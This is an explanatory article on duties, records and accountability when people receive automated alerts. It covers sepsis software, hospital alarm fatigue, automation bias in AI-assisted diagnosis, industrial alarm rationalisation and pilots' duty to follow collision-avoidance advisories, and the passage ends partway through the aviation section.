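# Acting on automated alerts: response duties, records and accountability in medicine, aviation and finance

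## What does an automated alert ask of the person who receives it?

An automated alert is a signal that a computer system sends to a person when it detects or predicts something that may need action. Cockpit equipment warns pilots of another aircraft on a collision course, hospital software warns nurses that a patient may be getting worse, and bank software flags payments that look like money laundering. The operator is the person who receives the alert and can act on it. Machines now do much of the monitoring in these fields, but a person usually still decides what to do, and law, professional rules and employers' procedures all affect that decision.

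In an invented case, hospital software flags a ward patient at 02:10 for possible sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The nurse is helping another patient who has fallen, and she sees the message at 02:35. The flagged patient is drowsy, but he had a strong painkiller at midnight, so she hesitates. She phones the doctor at 02:50. By morning the patient is in intensive care, and his family has heard that forty minutes passed between the alert and the call. Did the nurse have to leave the patient who had fallen? How long did she have to respond? What will the hospital's records show for those forty minutes, and who is accountable for them?

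### From trigger to record

Several steps separate the patient's decline from the doctor's treatment, and time can be lost at each. The system has to trigger and display the alert. The operator has to notice it, judge it and act, and a person or a system has to record what happened. In *Alarm initiated activities*, Stanton (1994) used reports from engineers at industrial control desks, where alerts are usually called "alarms", to draw up a similar sequence: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor.

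Delay can begin before there is an alert. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert tested in five Saudi hospitals in the SCREEN trial. The software gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness, and two points within twelve hours produce an alert. But staff record blood pressure and breathing only every four hours, and consciousness every twelve. A patient who worsens just after a round can therefore wait almost four hours before staff enter the readings that could trigger an alert.

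Designers sometimes deliberately delay an alert. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, studied TREWS, a machine-learning system for sepsis in American hospitals. After feedback from clinicians, its developers delayed the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because doctors may reject a warning if they find no symptoms at the bedside. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) describes the same trade-off in timing in industrial plants. An operator may accept an early alarm, put off the response and then forget it, but a late alarm leaves too little time to respond safely.

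In the Saudi hospitals, the bedside nurse gets a pop-up and the charge nurse gets a sound on a mobile device. The doctor sees a message only on opening that patient's file, so until then the doctor's response depends on the nurse's call. The doctor can also choose "remind me later", and the message returns the next time the file is open.

Noticing a fault can be hard. Stanton reports experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people dealing with one fault would not act on another. Eye-movement recordings showed that they looked at a fault many times before they intervened. They may have thought the evidence too weak or not recognised the reading as abnormal, but the explanation that fitted best was that they wanted to finish the first problem. Finishing first can be useful, because someone who breaks off may forget an important part of the first task. The invented nurse behaves much like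 the people in these experiments during the first twenty-five minutes.

Many systems then require the operator to acknowledge the alert. Acknowledgement is easy to count, but it is weak evidence that the operator acted on the alert. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, nurses in SCREEN acknowledged alerts for 73.4% of the patients who triggered one, and physicians for 72.3%. Yet only 14.2% of those patients had a lactate test, a standard blood test in sepsis, within twelve hours, compared with 10.3% on wards where the software hid the alert. Some of the gap between acknowledgement and testing may reflect sound judgment, since a doctor who looks and finds no sepsis has less reason to order the test. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports an acknowledgement rate of only 13% for sepsis alerts at one large American health system in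 2023.

Judgment takes time because an alert seldom gives the cause. In Stanton's example, a pump may be overheating because it is faulty, the vessel that feeds it is empty, the pipe is blocked or the valve is closed, and each cause needs a different remedy. The nurse had the same difficulty with a drowsy patient and a painkiller. When TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of them within an hour and 73% within three hours, so forty minutes is not slow by comparison.

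*Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese emergency department where a nurse must assess the patient within five minutes of the alert and the core team must reach the bedside within fifteen (the paper's account of patient screening gives the nurse ten minutes). The protocol names a person responsible for each step. After its introduction, the share of patients who received all the first-hour treatments on time rose from 14.12% to 23.66%. This is a meaningful gain, but comparing two periods cannot rule out the effect of other changes in the department, and about three in four patients still did not receive every treatment within the hour.

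Researchers disagree about whether most of the delay in treating sepsis comes before or after the decision to treat. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, split the delay at the moment the doctor orders treatment. More than half of their 99 patients waited over three hours after the order for treatment to start, and long delays before or after the order were associated with more deaths. The study covers one hospital, and its groups of promptly treated patients had only nine and ten people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* suggests that more of the delay comes before the decision. It cites a study of four hospitals in which crowding lengthened triage and assessment but barely changed the time between a completed assessment and antibiotics.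 A faster alert would therefore help those four hospitals more than Zhang's.

The last step is to record the response. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) gives an alarm system two functions, to warn and to keep a log. It treats response times as a check on the system, with very short ones as suspicious as very long ones. The Chinese protocol requires a record of when the alert was received, when the assessment was completed and when the doctor was notified. With those times, an investigator could divide the invented nurse's forty minutes into twenty-five before she saw the message and fifteen after. Without them, the investigator would have only the total, and even measuring that requires agreement on when to start the clock. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review of published studies, found nine that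 started the clock when the patient entered the emergency department, six that started it at triage and only one that started it at the alert. A Korean study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, urges caution about its response times partly because nobody had measured whether staff acknowledged the alerts.

### Binding, overridable and investigative alerts

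The operator's duty depends first on the kind of alert. The operator must follow a binding alert at once unless a stated exception applies. The standard example is the resolution advisory (RA), an instruction from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system to its pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow an RA immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This leaves pilots almost nothing to weigh up, which is appropriate because they have seconds to decide.

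An overridable alert is one the operator may decline or proceed against after using judgment. Doing either is called overriding the alert. Most sepsis alerts are overridable. The doctors whom Henry and colleagues interviewed saw diagnosis and treatment as their responsibility and relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with TREWS. An operator may reject the conclusion of such an alert but may not ignore the alert itself. In the Saudi hospitals, for example, the software prompts the doctor to assess the patient and record whether the findings fit sepsis. A "yes" silences the alert for twenty-four hours and a "no" for twelve. The procedure accepts a "no" as long as the doctor has assessed the patient.

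An investigative alert requires an inquiry by a deadline, but no set action. A bank's monitoring program might flag a customer who receives many small transfers and sends the whole sum abroad the same day. A compliance analyst then looks into the account and may find that a family business is paying a supplier. If suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. The time allowed is days or weeks, and the analyst's duty is to investigate competently, whatever the result.

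Control-room engineers use "alarm" for a signal that needs prompt action and "alert" for a less urgent one, such as a message that a vessel has reached its working temperature. A nurse or a bank analyst would call both of these alerts.

### Blocks and automatic actions

An alert leaves the operator physically able to carry on, while a block prevents that. Prescribing software applies a soft block when it holds a dangerous dose until the doctor enters a reason, and a hard block when that doctor cannot order the dose at all. The difference between an alert and a soft block matters when something goes wrong, because a doctor who typed a reason to get past the block acted to override it, whereas a nurse who missed an alert failed to act.

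In an automatic action, the machine carries out the response itself. Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes a function that lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre, which prevents excessive or incorrect reactions by the crew. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports that, in trials at Toulouse, automatic responses cut the delay after a resolution advisory (RA) to no more than four seconds. The pilots' job is then to watch the manoeuvre and step in if it goes wrong.

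Industrial plants often use both alarms and automatic trips. The alarm gives the operator a chance to fix a problem before the trip shuts the equipment down. Where there is no trip, the operator may be the last safeguard. The Energy Institute cites an industry guide, EEMUA 191, which advises against ever claiming a failure rate below one in a hundred for a safety function that depends on someone answering an alarm. A plant that needs a lower rate cannot get it by telling the operator to try harder.

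### The four possible results

An alert is true or false, and the operator acts on it or declines it.

| | The condition is present | The condition is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator acts | Acted on a true alert: timely help | Acted on a false alert: needless treatment, manoeuvre or inquiry |
| Operator declines | Declined a true alert: the danger goes unanswered | Declined a false alert: no harm, and little to show for it |

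Some of these results are easier to see than others. When someone dismisses a true alert, there may be an injured patient and an angry family. Acting on false alerts does a little harm to each of many people, few of whom will ever connect it with an alert. No one opens an inquiry when a nurse correctly dismisses a false alert.

Let *p* be the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value), *M* the harm from declining a true alert and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. If the operator has only the alert to go on, acting does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). For example, if needless treatment does a tenth of the harm of a missed case, acting does less harm on average whenever more than one alert in eleven (about 9%) is true.

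Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, well above that threshold. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where 895 alerts led to 503 completed checks by nurses. The nurse was worried about sepsis in only 40 of those checks (8%), and in 12 of 532 in a second group. A nurse's worry is not a diagnosis, but if these figures are close to the true rate, treating every flagged child would do more harm than good under the assumptions above. Most of the value comes from having the nurse check the child.

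If the hospital or a court counts only the true alerts that staff declined, both *F* and the threshold drop to zero for the operator. The safest way to keep a job is then to act on every alert, however unlikely, and let patients bear the harm from the false ones. Several of the twenty clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues had similar fears. They worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where the clinician disagreed, and that patients would suffer from over-treatment.

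The SCREEN results suggest that alerts can lead to harm. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, visible alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death in hospital after statistical adjustment. They were also associated with more gut infections from *Clostridioides difficile*, which often follow antibiotics, and more patients newly needing kidney replacement therapy (4.5% against 3.6%, in Critical Care Reviews' summary). The crude death rates were almost the same, 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without, so the benefit appears only after adjustment for differences between wards and periods during a pandemic. These totals don't show how many of the harmed patients had a false alert, but a hospital that tracked only missed sepsis would not have seen any of these harms.

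### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People who ask who was responsible for the forty minutes may mean any of three things. One is whose task it was to act. On the invented ward, the nurse had to check the patient and call the doctor, and the doctor had to decide on treatment. Somebody at the hospital also had to make that response possible. The Energy Institute's principles of alarm design include that every alarm should have a defined response and that the operator should have enough time to carry it out. If the hospital switched on the software without deciding who would cover for a nurse busy with a fall, it had failed at that task before 02:10.

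Accountability means owing an explanation to someone who can impose consequences, such as an employer, a licensing body or a regulator, whether or not anyone was harmed. In the Saudi trial, ward managers could see on a dashboard how often and how quickly nurses notified the medical team, and they received reports every two weeks. A nurse might have to explain a slow response even if the patient went home well.

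Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or an order to pay compensation. It has its own tests, which for a negligence claim usually include whether the operator took reasonable care and whether the lapse caused the harm. So if a call at 02:10 would have made no difference to the patient, the nurse may owe her manager an explanation for acting late but owe the family no compensation. In many legal systems, an employer such as the hospital must pay for the negligence of its staff at work. It may also be liable for its own failings, including a night rota that left one nurse to deal with a fall and a sepsis alert at the same time.

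## Why do alerts go unanswered, and what procedures make a response possible?

Even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alerts if the condition it screens for is rare. The proportion of alerts that are false depends on prevalence (the share of people who have the condition), sensitivity (the share of people with the condition who trigger an alert) and specificity (the share of people without it who trigger none).

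Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a condition with 2% prevalence, using software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 200 patients who have the condition, 160 trigger an alert. Of the 9,800 who don't, 10% also trigger one, which makes 980 false alerts. The positive predictive value is therefore 160 out of 1,140, or about 14%, and roughly six alerts in seven are false. In general:

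Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alerts that are correct to only 17%. Raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 62%, because most patients don't have the condition and even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts.

The share of alerts that are true, 14%, is above the 9% threshold in the earlier example, so an operator with unlimited time would be justified in acting on every alert. But 100 alerts at ten minutes each take 1,000 minutes, and a twelve-hour shift has 720. A nurse who did nothing else would leave 28 alerts unanswered. About 14 of the 100 are true, so if she chose which alerts to answer at random, she would miss about four true ones. If other care took half her shift, she would miss about nine.

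When staff don't have time to check every alert, a less sensitive system can help them find more patients. If the hospital sets a stricter threshold that lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 97%, the software produces 414 alerts instead of 1,140, and 29% of the 414 are true. Staff who can check only 400 alerts then find about 116 patients, compared with about 56 at the original setting. This again assumes that they choose alerts at random, and nurses do better than that.

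### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond more slowly or weakly to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. Much of the evidence comes from hospital bedside monitors, which track heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen. Hospital staff call these monitors' alerts alarms.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Reviewers watched the recordings and judged that 87.1% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the general ward had not required an intervention or a consultation. Many of these "nonactionable" alarms were accurate. About three-quarters of the intensive care alarms correctly reported the patient's state, so better sensors alone would not have eliminated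 most of the nonactionable alarms.

The researchers timed how long nurses took to respond to an alarm, either by entering the room or by looking through the door or window, when no clinician was already there. In intensive care, the median was 1.6 minutes when the patient had had fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the time within which nurses answered three-quarters of alarms rose from 17.8 minutes after few nonactionable alarms to 57.6 minutes after 80 or more.

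Alert fatigue would explain this pattern, but so might workload, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may be busier. The sample was too small to separate the two explanations, and the slowest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that a later, larger study by the same group covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and found an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. Responses to urgent alarms were faster. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives a response time of 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where Bonafide works, reports an average of under one minute for actionable alarms. Bonafide told HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* that the nurses were very good at predicting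 which alarms would matter. Slow responses put none of the 100 children at risk, though with a sample that size the true share of children put at risk could be as high as about 3%.

An unanswered alarm is weak evidence of neglect. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) describes a children's unit where nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that the patient needed nothing more.

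Newer research also finds that staff prioritize serious alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined 396,011 alarms collected from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones in 132. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed confirmation of a severe alarm by one second, but only about five extra alarms an hour caused the same delay for a less severe one. However, confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were true.

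*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (2026) surveyed 175 nurses in neonatal and children's intensive care and found that those with more alarm fatigue also reported more reasons for missed care, but the link was weak. Such surveys cannot establish that alarms caused the missed care, because short staffing could lead to both alarm fatigue and missed care.

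### Automation bias

People also make the opposite mistake of following a machine that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contrary information, and traces the idea to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which a clinician does nothing because the system gave no prompt. For example, a nurse who takes a silent sepsis monitor as proof that the patient is well makes an error of omission.

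The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The suggested ratings were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The system was simulated and its errors were deliberate, so these results are not an estimate of how often radiologists go wrong in ordinary work.

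Training may not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a twenty-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat.

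A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tried to make doctors more selective about trusting ChatGPT's advice. It randomised 72 doctors to see the advice alone or with two cues: ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green light for each case. The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The coloured lights were also automated, using ratings from three other language models.

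Clinicians differ in how readily they defer to AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study made up mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly relied on their own judgment rather than on AI.

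These experiments tested diagnostic advice in written cases or images, so their results may not apply to alerts on a busy ward. But both errors may come partly from people learning how often a system is right. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions, while the ward nurses had heard a hundred alarms for every one that mattered. If so, cutting false alerts will make people respond faster, but it may also make them less likely to question the alerts that remain.

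### How the process industries limit alarms

Refineries and chemical plants faced alarm overload earlier than most hospitals did. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes: a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, the number of alarms made the operators less effective, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

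The operators struggled to find the fault because one of the readings they needed was wrong. If a written rule had set when to shut the unit down, such as after a certain number of alarms that nobody could explain, they would not have had to find the fault first.

The disaster led HSE to view alarm systems more critically and publish guidance, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Plants now also use the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The guide first appeared in 1999, and PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) announced its fourth edition.

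HSE and the Energy Institute share the principle that every alarm needs a defined response and enough time to carry it out. Engineers check this in a review called rationalisation, where they record each alarm's cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how much time is available. According to an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the review is partly meant to win operators' trust, since people respond more dependably if they believe every alarm is valid.

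In a hypothetical example, a storage tank's alarm sounds when the tank is 90% full. The level rises one percentage point every two minutes, so the tank will overflow in twenty minutes. The operator needs three minutes to notice and check the alarm, and a colleague needs ten to walk out and close a valve. The alarm therefore sounds early enough, with seven minutes to spare. If it sounded at 95%, they would have only ten minutes for a response that takes thirteen, and the engineers would have to lower the setting or fit an automatic valve. A signal that a pump has started, which requires nothing from the operator, should be logged without a sound.

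The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes the review of a plant's alarms as a continuing process. The company first writes an alarm philosophy, which defines terms, assigns roles and gives a method for setting priorities. Engineers then identify possible alarms from hazard studies and from what operators tell them. A team with a range of expertise reviews the list, and any change it makes needs formal approval. The company then monitors the alarms and uses the results in the next review.

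An existing plant can start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly, because fixing a few of them may remove much of the load. The team can also use the past month's or year's alarms to work out how many would have sounded under the proposed settings. If the metrics are still poor, the team has to review the full list of alarms.

The guidance gives these benchmarks for each operator's console in a large plant with a central control room:

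| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in steady operation | About 1 alarm in ten minutes | More than 2 in ten minutes |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than about ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the number drops below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover before the next alarm. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more are high, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities badly.

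The industrial figure of one alarm every ten minutes comes to 72 in a twelve-hour shift, the most that the nurse in the earlier calculation could answer. The two busier Swedish emergency departments had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour, or about three every ten minutes. The comparison suggests that a plant engineer would regard these departments as overloaded. However, hospitals can't simply copy the industrial figure, because many bedside alarms take seconds to deal with and, under the guidance, other industries should adjust the numbers.

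Averages matter less during an emergency, when one fault can set off dozens of alarms. AIChE's article recommends suppressing low-priority alarms for a set period, which should remove about 80% of the total if priorities are assigned correctly. A more complicated method suppresses the alarms that engineers expect in a given state, such as those for low pressure and low temperature after a unit has shut down.

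### Counting a person as a safety layer

Industrial plants use several independent safeguards against the same accident, and engineers sometimes count an operator's response to an alarm as one of them. They usually assume the response works nine times in ten. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, the alarm and the operator would then reduce that to once in a hundred years.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm as "highly managed" if the plant relies on an operator's response to it to protect against a major accident. These alarms need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones. If the plant claims that the response reduces the risk by more than a factor of ten, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve become part of a safety instrumented system and must meet a stricter standard. Even then, the plant cannot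 claim a failure rate lower than one in a hundred, the limit that the Energy Institute cites.

The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, which AIChE's article limits to cases where the action is simple and well documented and the operator has clear, reliable signs that it is necessary. In a poor system the response might fail half the time, and the tank in the example would overflow once in twenty years. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that the instrument must work, the alarm must be enabled, and the operator must know what to do and do it correctly. Sometimes two people have to respond. If the instrument and both people each performed correctly 95% of the time, independently, the whole response would succeed only 86% of the time.

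*Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), published by the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, concludes from the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island that a plant's safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. This is a sensible aim where a machine can take the action safely, but it is less useful on a hospital ward, where someone still has to examine the patient.

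### Procedures for a response

Someone with a duty to respond to an alert needs a procedure that makes the response possible. The procedure should name a recipient for the alert, set a time limit and describe the response in writing. It also has to provide for escalation and for cover when the recipient is absent. The organisation has to run drills and review the alert thresholds. Hospitals have their own alarm standards, but these basic arrangements apply in any field.

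The Swedish interviews illustrate why an alert needs a named recipient. No one was assigned to watch the central monitors. Almost all staff thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, though the nurse probably had the final say. A physician with ten years' experience said the beeping could go on while the nurse was away because the assistant nurse and the doctor each thought it was someone else's problem. Sending an alert to everyone gives each recipient a reason to wait, even though it may feel safer than sending it to one person.

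The time limit for responding to an alert should be the time until the harm occurs minus the time needed to act, as it is for the storage tank. It should start when the system raises the alert. If it started when the nurse opened the message, only fifteen of the forty minutes that the patient waited in the hypothetical sepsis case would count toward the limit.

Written instructions help to a limited extent. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received an alarm manual. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half of the alarms still got an inadequate response. AIChE's article advises writing short instructions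 that omit what any trained operator knows and explain how to confirm that the alarm is real.

Staff need cover when they are busy as well as when they are absent. The invented nurse was on duty but busy, and a rota that named a second nurse for such moments would have solved the problem, provided the second nurse knew when the duty passed to her. Failed cover for absent monitoring staff was also one of the weaknesses at Citigroup when a trader entered a mistaken order in 2022.

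Escalation sends an unanswered alert to another named person after a set time. It works well as long as it is rare. If the nurse with 100 alerts passes on the 28 she cannot get to, the charge nurse receives 280 minutes of extra work. An organisation whose alerts escalate every day probably has badly set thresholds or too few staff.

Operators need drills because true alerts can be so rare that they give little practice. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* lists training on infrequent and unusual alarms among the things British regulators look for. Companies that rely on people to answer high-priority alarms onshore should also compare the time available with the time people need to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan and act. Given the research on automation bias, a good drill would include some alerts that are wrong and some faults that trigger no alert.

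The last procedure is to review the thresholds, and someone needs the authority to change them. At the children's hospital in Bonafide's study, a nurse could not adjust a monitor's limits without a physician's order. The Swedish nurses could change them before the doctor had seen the patient, but staff said this rarely happened. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier projects that cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50% through adjusting limits and preparing the skin properly before attaching electrodes. A review should also count the patients whom the system missed, or it will always favour fewer alerts.

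There is less evidence that these measures make people respond faster. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (2025) measured response times in two intensive care units before and after a programme to reduce alarm fatigue. The average rose from 1.8 to 2.3 seconds in one unit and from 3.2 to 4.7 seconds in the other. But the analysis excluded responses slower than twenty seconds, which are the ones a hospital would most want to prevent.

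### Is it always the designer's fault?

AIChE's article tells engineers to stop using operator error as an excuse. It argues that ignoring a system with many false alarms is rational, because every response takes time from other work, and that neither training nor discipline will change this. It also claims, without citing a study, that a 25% false alarm rate is enough to make operators stop relying on a system. The Swedish staff who answered severe alarms in 11 seconds are a counterexample. The general argument is still strong, because staff cannot fit 1,000 minutes of checking into a 720-minute shift.

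Not every unanswered alert is the designer's fault. In 2018, the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma blew out and caught fire. The day driller and the night driller had both switched off the entire alarm system. IOGP largely blames the system's design, which would have produced numerous non-critical alarms over the previous fourteen hours, and American investigators concluded that the alarms would not have warned the driller of the blowout anyway. But the crew had also skipped required checks on whether the well was flowing, and twice overlooked pressure at the surface before opening the blowout preventer. Neither check depended on the alarms. The drilling contractor had not made sure that crews followed its policy on flow checks.

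In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an intensive care nurse describes a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure fell. Someone had silenced the alarm, so staff found out late. The patient survived but did not recover as well as they had hoped. Having too many alarms may explain why someone silenced this one, but it doesn't establish that nobody had time to look at the patient first.

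AIChE's article also concedes that good alarm management cannot make up for an operator who wrongly assumes that an alarm is not real. Skill mattered among the radiologists too. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the novices, but they were still wrong more than half the time, so hiring experts would not have compensated for a bad system.

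Staffing is a separate cause of unanswered alerts, and usually neither the designer nor the operator controls it. HealthExec reports that nurses' response times grew by 15% with every hour of the shift, which, if it compounds, doubles them in about five hours. A designer can reduce the number of alarms that reach a tired nurse late in a shift, but the hospital decides how long she works and how many patients she has.

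## Must a pilot obey a collision warning?

A pilot must obey a resolution advisory (RA) in nearly every case, because it is a binding alert. But radar recordings from Europe and the United States suggest that pilots often respond late, too weakly or not at all.

### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

Resolution advisories (RAs) come from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. TCAS II meets the standard that international rules call ACAS II. It works independently of ground equipment and is a last resort when other measures have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

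The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains what triggers a warning from the collision avoidance system TCAS II. About once a second, the system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, radio devices that report altitude. It then estimates the time until each aircraft will be at its closest. In the simplest form, this is the distance between the two aircraft divided by their closing speed.

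If two jets at 30,000 feet approach head-on at a combined 900 knots, the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The system issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before their closest point, when they are some 12 nautical miles apart, and a resolution advisory (RA) at about 35 seconds, when they are just under 9 miles apart. These times are shorter at lower altitudes, and the system issues no RAs within 1,000 feet of the ground. For either alert, the two aircraft must also be close in altitude or about to reach the same altitude. A separate distance test detects aircraft that drift together slowly.

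A traffic advisory is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and a yellow or amber symbol on the display. The pilots should look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory (RA), but they must not manoeuvre yet. Controllers are often keeping the two aircraft properly apart, and an unexpected climb or descent could create a conflict. An RA gives a vertical instruction, such as to climb, descend or level off, and the cockpit instruments show the vertical speeds to avoid.

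If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first system to detect the threat selects a direction, up or down, and sends the other a message that rules out the same direction. EUROCONTROL calls "coordination" a slightly misleading word for this, because each system sends its choice without negotiating. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder identification number then reverses its resolution advisory (RA). In about 80% of encounters, only one aircraft receives an RA.

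Under this arrangement, each crew's safety depends on the other's response. A crew that ignores its RA still restricts what the other aircraft's system can do. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can create a greater risk than having no TCAS.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the crew received an automated resolution advisory (RA) to climb, while the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their RA, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who did not know about either RA. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

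The aircraft could have avoided each other if the Tupolev had descended while the Boeing stayed level, or if both crews had followed their RAs. The danger came from one crew following the controller and the other following TCAS. Even if controllers were usually right, pilots would still need a common rule about which instruction has priority.

Pilots have good reasons to give TCAS priority over a controller. It updates every second, while ground radar takes four to ten seconds, and it has its own aircraft's altitude to the nearest foot. A controller also has to notice the conflict, choose a solution and explain it by radio. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, a guide on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, warns that a pilot who climbs on a controller's instruction during a descend RA completely negates the collision avoidance logic.

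Pilots already had guidance before the collision to follow the RA if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, and the UK CAA (2002) reminded operators of this in a notice soon afterwards. In November of that year, EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002) warned that inappropriate responses seriously reduced the system's safety benefits. Prosecutors later charged staff at the controller's employer, while the lasting result for pilots was a firmer rule to follow the RA.

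### The rule and its exceptions

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA.

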